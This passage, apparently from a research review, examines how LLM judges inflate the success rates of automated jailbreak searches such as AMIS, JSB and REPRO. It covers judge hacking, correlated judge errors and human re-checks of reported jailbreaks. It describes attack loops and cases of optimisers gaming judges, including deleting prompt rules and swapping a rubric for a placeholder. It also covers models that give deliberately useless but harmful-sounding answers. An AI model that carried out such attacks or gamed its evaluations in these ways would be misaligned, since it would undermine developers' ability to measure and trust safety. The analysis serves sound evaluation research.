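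This evaluation changed the question but kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so it would not catch mistakes GPT-4o-mini makes under both wordings. AMIS also writes 125 new prompts per request, which gives the judge many chances to accept a harmless reply. The StrongREJECT scores suggest that many of the successes on Sonnet 4 are real. On Haiku, an average of 0.42 for the best replies means that many of the "broken" requests got answers of limited use.

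### What the alignment formula rewards

GPT-4o-mini produces both the grades and the labels that Koo and colleagues describe as ground truth. If it wrongly labels a harmless reply a success and also grades it 9, the rubric gets an alignment score of 89 for that reply.

They tried other models as the labeler and as the grader, with Haiku as the target. Changing only the labeler left the StrongREJECT score almost unchanged, at 0.41 and 0.43. Changing only the grader lowered it to 0.34 and 0.35. The search seems to depend more on the grader than on the labeler, as expected, because it uses the grades to choose prompts.

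A more basic problem is that the formula reaches 100 only if every failure gets a 1 and every success a 10. Such a rubric amounts to a pass/fail verdict, which restores the sparse signal that AMIS was meant to avoid. The toy example below compares two rubrics on the same four replies.

| Reply | Label | Rubric A: grade | Rubric A: alignment | Rubric B: grade | Rubric B: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
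| 1 | failed | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | failed | 3 | 77.8 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | failed | 5.5 | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | succeeded | 8 | 77.8 | 10 | 100 |
| Average | | | 76.4 | | 100 |

Rubric B has the better alignment score, but only rubric A lets a search detect that reply 3 came closer than reply 1.

The formula favours extreme grades even when the label is uncertain. If a reply has a probability $p$ of being labelled a success, the expected distance of a grade $s$ from the ideal is

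$$p(10 - s) + (1 - p)(s - 1).$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so the best grade is 10 if $p$ is above one half and 1 if it is below. With the squared distance, the best grade would be $1 + 9p$, so a reply with $p = 0.4$ would get a 4.6. Grades would then still fall in the middle of the scale where the label is hard to predict.

AMIS's rubrics did not collapse in this way, at least in their wording, since the published ones still describe middle grades. The average has other weaknesses. If 90% of the attacks in the log fail, a rubric that gives everything a 1 scores 90. Each rubric also gets its score from the prompts the search found while using it, so one rubric can score higher than another because the replies it graded were easier to grade.

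### Does rewriting the rubric help?

Koo and colleagues tested parts of the system on Claude 3.5 Haiku, again with 50 requests.

| Version | Success rate | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1–10 rubric, 25 steps | 86% | 0.28 |
| Fixed yes-or-no rubric, 25 steps | 80% | 0.41 |
| Fixed StrongREJECT rubric, 25 steps | 68% | 0.17 |
| Yes-or-no rubric with the outer loop | 74% | 0.40 |
| Full AMIS | 88% | 0.42 |

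The outer loop raised the success rate from 86% to 88%, a difference of one request. The StrongREJECT score rose more substantially, from 0.28 to 0.42, and it rose by a similar amount with a longer search, from 0.59 to 0.73.

It is unclear how much of that rise comes from the new rubrics. The outer loop also restarts the search each round, and no version keeps the restarts and inherited prompts but holds the rubric fixed. The closest test uses another attack, ActorBreaker, as the inner loop. Adding AMIS's outer loop to five iterations of ActorBreaker made one more request succeed with one grading scale and two more with another, and raised the StrongREJECT score by 0.02 and 0.05 respectively. The new rubrics may therefore contribute little.

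The paper's table also contradicts its claim that the fixed 1–10 rubric did best on both measures. The yes-or-no rubric had the higher StrongREJECT score, 0.41 against 0.28. The graded search got at least one accepted reply on more requests, but its replies were less useful. Each version apparently ran only once, so this doesn't show that verdicts are better, but it gives little support to the idea that they are too sparse to guide a search.

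Finer grades did not help either. AMIS's success rate fell to 72% with a scale from 1 to 100, and was 82% with a scale from 1 to 5. Koo and colleagues blame the noise in a wider range, which is plausible because a model can't reliably tell a 63 from a 67.

The rubric also led to grades as high as 9.0 for harmless replies, including a plan for a fireworks display and a forensic report on counterfeit money. Koo and colleagues consider such errors acceptable in exchange for missing fewer harmful replies. That may be reasonable for a safety filter, but in AMIS a mistaken 9 can put the prompt that produced the reply among the exemplars for the next step.

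### Feedback that names the weakness

A grade of 4 doesn't tell the attacker whether the reply was vague, incomplete or off topic. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, describe a search called JSB that separates these faults. Its judge, Jev, is a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In one call, it classifies how the target handled the request (for example by refusing, changing the subject or complying) and grades the reply's relevance, specificity and completeness. The overall score is

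$$m = P_{\text{engage}} \times S,$$

where $P_{\text{engage}}$ is the probability that the target complied at least partly and $S$ is specificity, from 0 to 1. Multiplying means that a reply with no specific content scores 0, however willing the target was.

The program uses the separate grades to decide what to try next. If a reply scores higher than the conversation's previous best and the target has engaged, the program tells the attacker to improve specificity or completeness, whichever has the lower grade. Otherwise, the program switches to another approach from a fixed list. Once a conversation has tried the whole list, the program restarts it from the best point reached by any of the six parallel conversations. The attacker sees only the target's reply, a single grade from 1 to 10, a one-sentence diagnosis and the instruction for the next attempt.

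With ten queries per request, JSB succeeded on an average of 84% of 100 AdvBench requests across five open models from 2024 or earlier, compared with 73% for TAP and 59% for PAIR. HarmBench's classifier, which none of the searches used for feedback, determined which attempts succeeded. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a 2026 model, JSB reached 19% and TAP 15% with ten queries, and 31% and 25% with 40. JSB with ten queries therefore did worse on this model than TAP with 40.

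A graded score also lets the tester choose when to stop. On the five open models, stopping at a score of 0.7 took 8.9 queries on average and gave an 88% success rate. A threshold of 0.8 took 13.0 queries and gave 91%. Raising it to 0.9 took 22.3 queries and did not improve the success rate further.

It is hard to say how much of JSB's lead comes from the diagnosis, because Tan and colleagues did not test JSB without the diagnostic feedback. They also gave it a different in-loop judge from the other methods and a ready-made list of approaches. The limit of ten queries is poorly suited to PAIR, which they set up with 30 parallel streams, and to TAP, which needs several rounds to benefit from its tree.

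One result suggests that explicit guidance helps a weaker attacker. When Tan and colleagues replaced the attacker, Mixtral, with the older Vicuna-13B, JSB's success rate on one target fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32%. Vicuna may be poor at working out why a prompt failed, so JSB's diagnosis may have helped it, but JSB's fixed list of approaches could have helped just as much.

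## How can a search come to please the judge without breaking the target?

A search can report jailbreaks that never happened without learning to fool the judge. This can happen when it makes many attempts, attacks a target that almost never fails, or reports the luckiest of several templates. A search can also learn what the judge rewards and produce more of it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, calls it "implicit judge hacking" when an attack collects false positives by sampling many replies, and "explicit judge hacking" when an attack uses the judge's score inside the optimisation. It puts PAIR in neither group because, it says, PAIR works without judge feedback. This is hard to reconcile with Chao and colleagues' description of PAIR, in which the attacker sees a score after every attempt. Most judge-scored searches probably do some implicit and some explicit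 judge hacking.

The rates in the calculations below are illustrative.

### Many tries at one request

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, and the target never gives a harmful one. After $n$ independent tries at a request, the chance that the judge has accepted at least one reply is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n.$$

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 21% in 24 tries and 63% in 100. A search that makes 24 tries at each of 50 requests would then report jailbreaks for about 11 of them on a target with no weakness.

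An error rate of 1% is optimistic. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open safety judges on 100 human-labelled replies, half of them harmless. The judges wrongly judged between 10% and 22% of the harmless replies to be harmful. At a 10% error rate, 24 tries would produce at least one false success 92% of the time. However, a well-defended target mostly gives plain refusals, which are probably easier to recognise than the harmless replies in a test set.

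The formula also assumes that errors fall evenly across requests. If the judge always accepted harmless replies to one request in a hundred and never accepted them for the others, its average error rate would still be 1%, but the share of false successes would stay at 1% however many tries the search made. Spreading errors unevenly across requests always lowers this share. So 21% is a ceiling for a judge with this average error rate as long as the search doesn't respond to the judge's scores, but a search that does respond to them can exceed it.

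### Rare successes

Now suppose that 0.5% of replies really are harmful. The judge detects 90% of these and still wrongly accepts 1% of the rest.

| Out of 10,000 replies | Number | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 45 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | about 100 |

Only 31% of the accepted replies are real successes.

The judge's errors also make progress hard to see. A developer who cuts the true rate from 5% to 0.5% has made the model ten times safer by this measure, but the share of replies that the judge accepts falls less than fourfold, from 5.5% to 1.4%. Further training can't bring that share below 1%, because the judge would still accept about that many replies by mistake.

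A search program that keeps accepted prompts as examples would store two false successes for every real one. Repeated tries also make the final report less accurate. If the search made up to 24 tries per request and stopped at the first acceptance, it would report 29% of requests as broken, but only 9% of all requests would have ended with a harmful reply.

### Picking the best of several templates

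The winner of a template search can look too good even if the judge never makes a mistake. Take ten templates that all truly succeed 30% of the time, and test each on 50 requests. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 6.5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the winning template appears to succeed about 40% of the time. With 50 templates, as the search in *Distract* produces, the winner would appear to succeed about 45% of the time. These figures assume that the scores vary independently. If some requests are easy for every template, the scores rise and fall together, and the highest score is on average closer to the true rate.

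Testing the winner on new requests exposes this kind of luck, because its average falls back to 30%. The test doesn't reveal false acceptances, since the judge makes the same mistakes on new requests.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the candidates differ in quality. Let the measured score $\hat x$ be the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ that averages zero, with both normally distributed. Then

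$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Suppose the templates' true success rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. A template that scores 45% then has an expected true rate of about 36%. The highest scorer's true rate will probably be below its score, but it is still the best choice, because this kind of noise doesn't make higher-scoring templates worse on average than lower-scoring ones. The noise does waste part of the search's effort.

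### When the search learns what the judge rewards

Directed exploitation can make this problem worse. If the judge scores responses higher for a feature unrelated to harm, such as technical vocabulary or a confident opening, templates that elicit that feature will score higher. The optimiser then finds the feature in the same way as it would find a real weakness. The feature may also be much easier to elicit than harmful content, because developers train the target to resist harmful requests but not to avoid technical vocabulary.

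In another illustrative case, a judge accepts 90% of harmful replies and 1% of ordinary harmless ones, but 40% of harmless replies with some feature F.

| | Template X | Template Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 20% | 5% |
| Harmless replies with F | 0% | 57% |
| Other harmless replies | 80% | 38% |
| Replies the judge accepts | 19% | 28% |
| Judge precision | 96% | 16% |

The search keeps Y, although X gets four times as many harmful replies. Checking the judge beforehand might not have helped. If one in 100 harmless replies in the test sample had feature F, the judge's false acceptance rate on that sample would have been 1.4%. On template Y's replies it is 24%, because the search has moved to replies that the same judge grades badly. Unlike the lucky template, Y would keep its lead if the tester measured again with more requests.

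*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) documents a clear case from several months of running self-improving agents on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. It is not a jailbreak study, but the agents' loop works much like a template search.

In the compliance work, a judge compared the agent's written reasons with those of a human reviewer and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser was not told about these terms, but it rewrote the agent's prompt so that the agent surrounded every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The test sets had at most 19 cases each and Wahi ran each test once, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise this large.

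Wahi also ran a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to make its scores for code match those of senior engineers. Agreement reached 80% on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full suite of 54 with the same instructions. If the full suite included those 15, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers had scored only the 15, and a model calibrated against their scores had labelled the rest. Still, the result suggests that systems such as AMIS, which tune a judge's rubric on replies from their own search, could overfit too.

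The same loops also exploited errors outside the judge. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer had the expected format, so the program gave every item a score of 3 out of 5. This constant score happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real grades, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program promoted the placeholder as the best version. In another case, a data-processing bug had marked a faulty contract as compliant, so the agent's correct objection counted as a mistake. The optimiser then removed the tax rules behind that objection from the agent's prompt.

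Wahi's examples are failures that one developer noticed, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The safeguards in Wahi's loops intervened 13 times in about 50 iterations, and not at all during one run on 100 cases.

Red-teaming loops have similar shortcuts. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, from a team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, describes a task in which the attacker has to get a given piece of personal data past a detector. The easiest way to win is to leave the data out, since the detector then has nothing to find. The team's training loop therefore gives no credit unless the data is present.

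The team also found 274 replies that its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had wrongly counted as breaking a particular policy. The target had done something else undesirable, and the judge had credited it to the wrong goal. In the team's hypothetical example, a request for a cake recipe gets someone's phone number instead, which is a privacy failure but doesn't meet the goal of getting a recipe. The 274 cases don't give an error rate, because the team selected replies for which the judge's explanation looked suspicious. *Reward Integrity* also cautions that a grader's error is not necessarily evidence that the attacker learned to exploit it. A rise in such errors during training would be stronger evidence.

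*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an attacker that quickly learned to score highly without providing meaningful evidence about the defence it was supposed to test. However, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports no significant examples of such reward hacking when the attacker trained on many goals, with detailed instructions and varied judge rewards. In initial experiments with a single goal and a single automatic detector as the reward, the attacks were simpler and reward hacking was more common. A narrow reward may be easier to exploit, although the two set-ups differed in several ways.

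### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how this happens when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to raise the reward model's score.

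Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised answers against a small model, the proxy, and checked the results with the large one, which they called the gold standard.

One of their methods, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. As $n$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score followed the curve

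$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the model would normally write. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best gold score is 1.0, at about $n = 150$. By $n = 60{,}000$ it has dropped to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted an experiment that went up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

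The kind of noise in the earlier formula can't produce that fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Suppose longer answers are usually better in the training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and the search then finds answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Template Y is another example, because feature F was rare in the sample used to check the judge.

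*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model, so the pattern is not limited to Gao and colleagues' set-up. But a tester can't use their curves to decide when to stop a jailbreak search, because the curves come from GPT-3-family models and small reward models, whereas a jailbreak judge is often a general-purpose model with a rubric. The optimiser may matter even more, because Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy actively and warned that the trends might not hold once models could. The coding agents in *Claudini* have since found shortcuts in their own scoring rules.

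### Tone, style and fixed ideas of harm

Some features of a reply affect a judge's verdict even when no search is exploiting them. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 replies as bullet points, news reports or stories without changing the meaning. New human labels agreed with the old ones at least 99% of the time. The judges were less consistent, especially on the stories.

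| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, as stories | Harmless replies accepted, original | Harmless replies accepted, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each rate comes from 50 replies, so 2 points is a single reply, and most of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The rise for HarmBench's classifier, though, is 12 replies. With the story style, three of the four judges missed more harm and falsely accepted fewer replies. A search using one of these judges would tend to abandon templates that produce fiction, even if they worked. A judge's sensitivity to style can therefore cause a search to miss real weaknesses as well as report false ones.

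Padding can have a similar effect. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after the replies, WildGuard missed every harmful one, although it had been the most accurate judge on the originals. They designed this as an attack on the judge, but a target that writes long replies might produce something like it by accident. Tone also affects judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

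A judge can also apply its own idea of what is harmful over the definition it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, including general models and specialised safety judges. The judges could learn from new information in the prompt, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. For example, if a bank forbids its chatbot to give investment advice, a judge that treats such advice as safe may fail to flag it even when the rubric includes the bank's policy. This error is consistent across requests, so a search can learn it.

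### Harmful-sounding answers that don't work

The target can also produce replies that are hard for any judge to grade. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or otherwise useless in practice. This tendency varied unpredictably, even within the same model family, with no apparent cause. More capable models were better at producing such answers.

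These replies fooled every jailbreak detector Panfilov and colleagues tested that reads only the target's output. They are harder to catch than the vague replies that StrongREJECT marks down, because a wrong answer can be both specific and convincing. To grade one correctly, a judge would need to know whether the instructions work. Simple classifiers that read the target's activations detected these answers reliably, but a tester needs access to the model's internals to use such classifiers.

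The search counts such a reply as a success even though the instructions don't work. Panfilov and colleagues compare the effect to a honeypot, a decoy that security teams set up to occupy intruders. If a model gives a would-be criminal instructions that fail, it arguably protects people better than its attack success rate suggests. But a developer can't rely on this, because the model might give a working answer to the next prompt.

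Even human labels don't necessarily show whether anyone could do damage with a reply. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the target had complied, so they could label a reply harmful even if its instructions would fail. Such labels are still a reasonable way to measure whether the safeguards held.

Developers may start training models to produce decoys, which are useless replies that look harmful. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) train models to prefer useless answers if their safeguards fail. In one of their examples, a user asks how to write hate mail to a public figure, and the model cheerfully recommends finding invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays and posting the letter to the wind. StrongREJECT, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and WildGuard all classified this reply as harmful, but a human did not. Pandey and colleagues have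 released 5,000 replies that most current judges wrongly flag. They report that, on average, the method reduced both the number of successful attacks and the usefulness of the harmful-looking replies that remained. An attack success rate can reflect only the first of these improvements, and a search against such a model could collect many useless replies.

### Why a majority vote can fail

Asking several judges and taking the majority verdict seems an obvious way to catch such errors, and it works well if the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies. At least two of them accept the same harmless reply with probability

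$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or 0.03%. After 100 tries, the chance of a false success is 3%, compared with 63% for a single judge.

Now suppose that half of each judge's errors come from a blind spot that all three share. The panel then wrongly accepts slightly more than 0.5% of harmless replies, and 100 tries give a 40% chance of a false success. If the judges share all their errors, voting changes nothing. Optimisation makes the problem worse. The vote blocks prompts that fool only one judge, so the false successes that still earn a reward come mostly from shared errors, and the reward pushes the search towards more of them.

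Judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%.

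Kohli summarises the loss as an effective number of independent votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

The nine judges had a correlation ($\rho$) of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with this correlation can't raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. The right answer to each question was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli estimates that shared difficulty accounts for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on these questions, though the questions have nothing to do with harm.

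Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better. On a general test, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, the correlation was 0.60, and the judges' majority vote was right 68% of the time, no better than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

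Choosing judges from different companies, as Gautam and colleagues did for AUTORISE, may therefore give less protection than it seems to. On the general test, Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07. These figures come from comparing two replies, so they may not carry over exactly to deciding whether one reply is harmful.

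*A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of request for which its judges' verdicts on harm were almost unanimous but consistently differed from people's. Its sample contains only replies that another automatic judge had already labelled harmful, so cases where several judges wrongly accept the same reply are more common in it than in ordinary use. But a judge-scored search filters replies in the same way, by keeping those that its own judge accepts.

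## How much of the reported success survives a second check?

A tester can find out how many reported jailbreaks are real by having people check the replies the judge counted as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit later accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML, did this for 6,642 replies.

### What people made of the accepted replies

The auditors drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and used them to attack four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They tried PAIR, the gradient-based method of Zou and colleagues (known as GCG) and three other attacks:

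- Direct prompting sends the plain request many times.
- GCG-REINFORCE is a version of GCG that also optimises a judge's score.
- Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 versions of the request, each with random changes to its characters, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored every reply from 0 to 1, and people labelled only replies that scored above 0.5. Most of the others were refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget.

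The auditors labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid workers on the platform Labelbox to label the other 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. The difference between levels 2 and 3 is small. At level 2 the target seems to engage but steers away or leaves things out, and at level 3 it gives some relevant information with heavy caveats or gaps. The auditors reviewed 90 of the paid workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

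The auditors then tested four safety judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of the replies. Half the replies chosen for each combination of target and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the auditors give both figures). HarmBench's classifier was right on only 45% of Llama's replies to direct prompting, and on 58% of the larger Gemma's.

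A badly placed threshold can make a good judge look poor, which may have happened to GPT-4 Turbo in Chao and colleagues' test. The auditors therefore also measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and guessing gives 0.5. On Llama's replies, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, so moving its threshold would not have helped much. The averaged scores of several judges did not clearly match the human ratings either.

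### A test made of hard cases

These results and the agreement of around 90% that some judges reached in earlier tests can both be true, because the auditors tested only replies that StrongREJECT had already accepted, which leaves out nearly all the plain refusals. Suppose a search produces 9,000 obvious refusals and 1,000 replies that StrongREJECT would accept. A judge that gets 99% of the refusals and 55% of the other replies right has an overall accuracy of about 95%, although it does little better than guessing on the replies that matter most for the success rate.

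The filter also makes the four judges look worse than they would on unfiltered responses. If they respond to much the same features as StrongREJECT, the responses that pass the filter will differ little in those features, leaving the judges with little to tell them apart. All four are also specialised safety judges from 2024, so the audit doesn't show how well a recent general-purpose model with a detailed rubric would do.

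*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that 1,437 of the 6,642 replies were harmful (78%) and 5,205 were harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts are almost certainly right. According to the auditors, the number of replies falls as the label rises from 1 to 5, so the two harmless labels, 1 and 2, must cover at least two fifths of the replies, which rules out 22%.

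So of the replies that StrongREJECT had accepted, people considered only about 22% harmful. This arguably matters more than the coin flip result, because it is the precision of a widely used judge on the output of real attacks. Souly and colleagues had found almost no average error in the StrongREJECT rubric, but they tested it on replies that hadn't been filtered this way. The 22% depends on the mix of attacks and on the threshold of 0.5, so it isn't a general rate. It also makes the 95% agreement on labels less impressive, because a worker who called every reply harmless would have been right about 78% of the time.

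The auditors offer a subset of 41 requests, ReliableBench, on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. They picked these requests because the judges had done best on them, so some of the improvement is probably luck, as with the winner of a template search. They also collected 971 replies that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly, which developers can use to test new judges.

### Does a longer search produce more harm?

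The auditors followed several attacks step by step. Human ratings of the replies' harmfulness stayed roughly flat, the judges' scores did not rise consistently, and the replies did not become easier to judge. The auditors suggest that current methods may be optimising noise in the judge.

The filter weakens this conclusion because people label only the replies that StrongREJECT accepts. Suppose it accepts 10 of 1,000 replies early in a search, 3 of them harmful, and 400 of 1,000 later, 120 of them harmful. In both cases, 30% of the labeled replies are harmful, even though the target gives forty times as many harmful replies later in the search.

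In an appendix, the auditors offer a similar explanation. They think attacks mostly overcome the target's refusals rather than make the content more harmful, and that their filter had removed most refusals from the start. The flat ratings are therefore good evidence that later successes are no more harmful than early ones, but weak evidence that the search achieves nothing.

The audit is also a poor test of whether judge feedback causes the problem, because it counts PAIR, which uses judge feedback, among the attacks that don't.

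### Correcting a success rate

In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the auditors corrected for the judge's mistakes. They multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. For example, if the judge accepts a reply to 90% of requests, and 20% of accepted replies are harmful, the corrected rate is 18%.

This makes sense for a search that stops at the first accepted reply, as long as the judge is equally precise on every request. It is too harsh for a search that continues. If the judge accepts $K$ replies to the same request with precision $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

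$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If the judge's precision is 20% and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one accepted reply is a real success is 20% for one reply and 89% for ten. The auditors therefore recommend collecting several accepted replies per request. Best-of-N's fall from first to last thus depends partly on how the correction treats repeated successes.

### Human ratings that found real gains

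Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, based their correction on the second formula. They trained an attacker model to get higher scores from StrongREJECT, and used human labels to check whether the improvement was real. They started from the audit's warning about false positives and, like some of the auditors, work at the Technical University of Munich.

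For each pairing of attack and target, one member of the team labelled up to 100 replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or target had produced them. The team used these labels to estimate the judge's precision for that pairing, put the estimate into the formula for each request, and averaged the results over all the requests.

The corrected rates were lower than the judge's, especially for a Llama 3 model with the Circuit Breakers defence. But the trained attacker still clearly beat the untrained version it started from, and kept a high success rate against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with a content filter.

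The judge's score was a noisy measure of success. When the untrained attacker faced the Circuit Breakers model, the judge, StrongREJECT, accepted only 65 replies as successful, so the annotator could label all of them. The attack succeeded on 36.7% of requests according to the judge, but on 11.7% according to the annotator. These rates match 22 and 7 of the study's 60 training requests.

The corrected rates may overstate the trained attacker's success, because the formula assumes that the judge is equally precise on every request. Suppose the judge accepts 20 replies to each of two requests. All 20 replies to the first request are harmless, and 8 of the 20 replies to the second are harmful. Overall precision is 20%, so the formula gives each request a 99% chance of being broken, although only the second was. Once an attack collects many accepted replies per request, the correction hardly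 lowers its success rate. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that precision may vary between requests.

They also rescored the replies to 40 requests not used in training, this time with HarmBench's classifier. On the Circuit Breakers model, training raised the success rate from 25% to 72% when StrongREJECT was the judge, but only from 50% to 60% when the classifier was. On two models with other defences, the success rate rose by 20 to 30 percentage points under both judges. Some of the improvement on Circuit Breakers may therefore be specific to the judge used to train the attacker.

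Labels from a single annotator who also helped write the paper are weak evidence, though blind labelling guards against the most obvious bias. The auditors rated how harmful the accepted replies were, while Limbach and colleagues counted the requests that got at least one harmful reply. Their finding is compatible with the audit's flat ratings, because a search can get harmful replies to more requests without changing how harmful the accepted replies are.

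### A perfect score with the judge in the loop

In October 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, reported a 100% success rate on all 36 models they attacked, including GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. All the targets date from before 2026. Their search works as follows:

1. A small open model, Mistral 7B, rewrites one starting prompt into a batch of 24 candidates, and the program sends them all to the target.
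2. The judge, Qwen3-8B, classifies each reply as compliance or refusal. If it accepts any of them, the search stops and the request counts as broken.
3. Otherwise the program keeps the three best candidates and has Mistral rewrite or merge the promising ones. It chooses rewriting strategies from a library of 58, partly according to how well they have worked before.
4. Mistral discards new candidates that it expects to fail. The program sends 21 of the rest to the target and returns to step 2.

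The 36 results come from 50 AdvBench requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed also report 100% on 100 JailbreakBench requests for four of the targets, and on 200 HarmBench requests for eleven of them.

As in the original PAIR, the same judge determines when the search stops and which attempts are reported as successes, so a false acceptance permanently raises the reported success rate. If the judge rejects every reply, the search continues. The longest recorded run made 5,589 queries. A request counts as a failure only if the search stalls after three restarts or reaches an iteration limit.

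Another attempt can therefore usually make up for a false rejection, but not for a false acceptance. By the earlier illustrative calculation, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies could mark 21% of requests as broken after the first 24 queries.

Under this stopping rule, a perfect score on 36 models doesn't show that they are equally weak. In a separate experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed limited the search to 100 iterations and removed its components one at a time. The full system reached 100% on GPT-4o-mini and 98% on Llama 3.3 70B. Without merging, or with strategies picked at random, it reached 88% to 90%. Each version ran only once, and none of the individual differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

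The 36 results aren't independent either. The strategy library grows from run to run, and up to eight of the first 24 candidates can come from attacks that succeeded on earlier requests. An attack that the judge wrongly accepted can therefore help start later searches, much as a false success spreads through a pool of exemplars.

### What the median of 24 queries means

The median search used 24 queries, the size of the first batch. More than half of the searches ended before the program had revised anything. The mean was 161 queries because a few requests took thousands.

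Both figures come from 211 searches on five targets, the only ones for which Alotaibi and Ahmed had kept query logs. Ninety of these searches targeted Gemma 2 9B and used a set of only 50 requests, so some requests must appear more than once.

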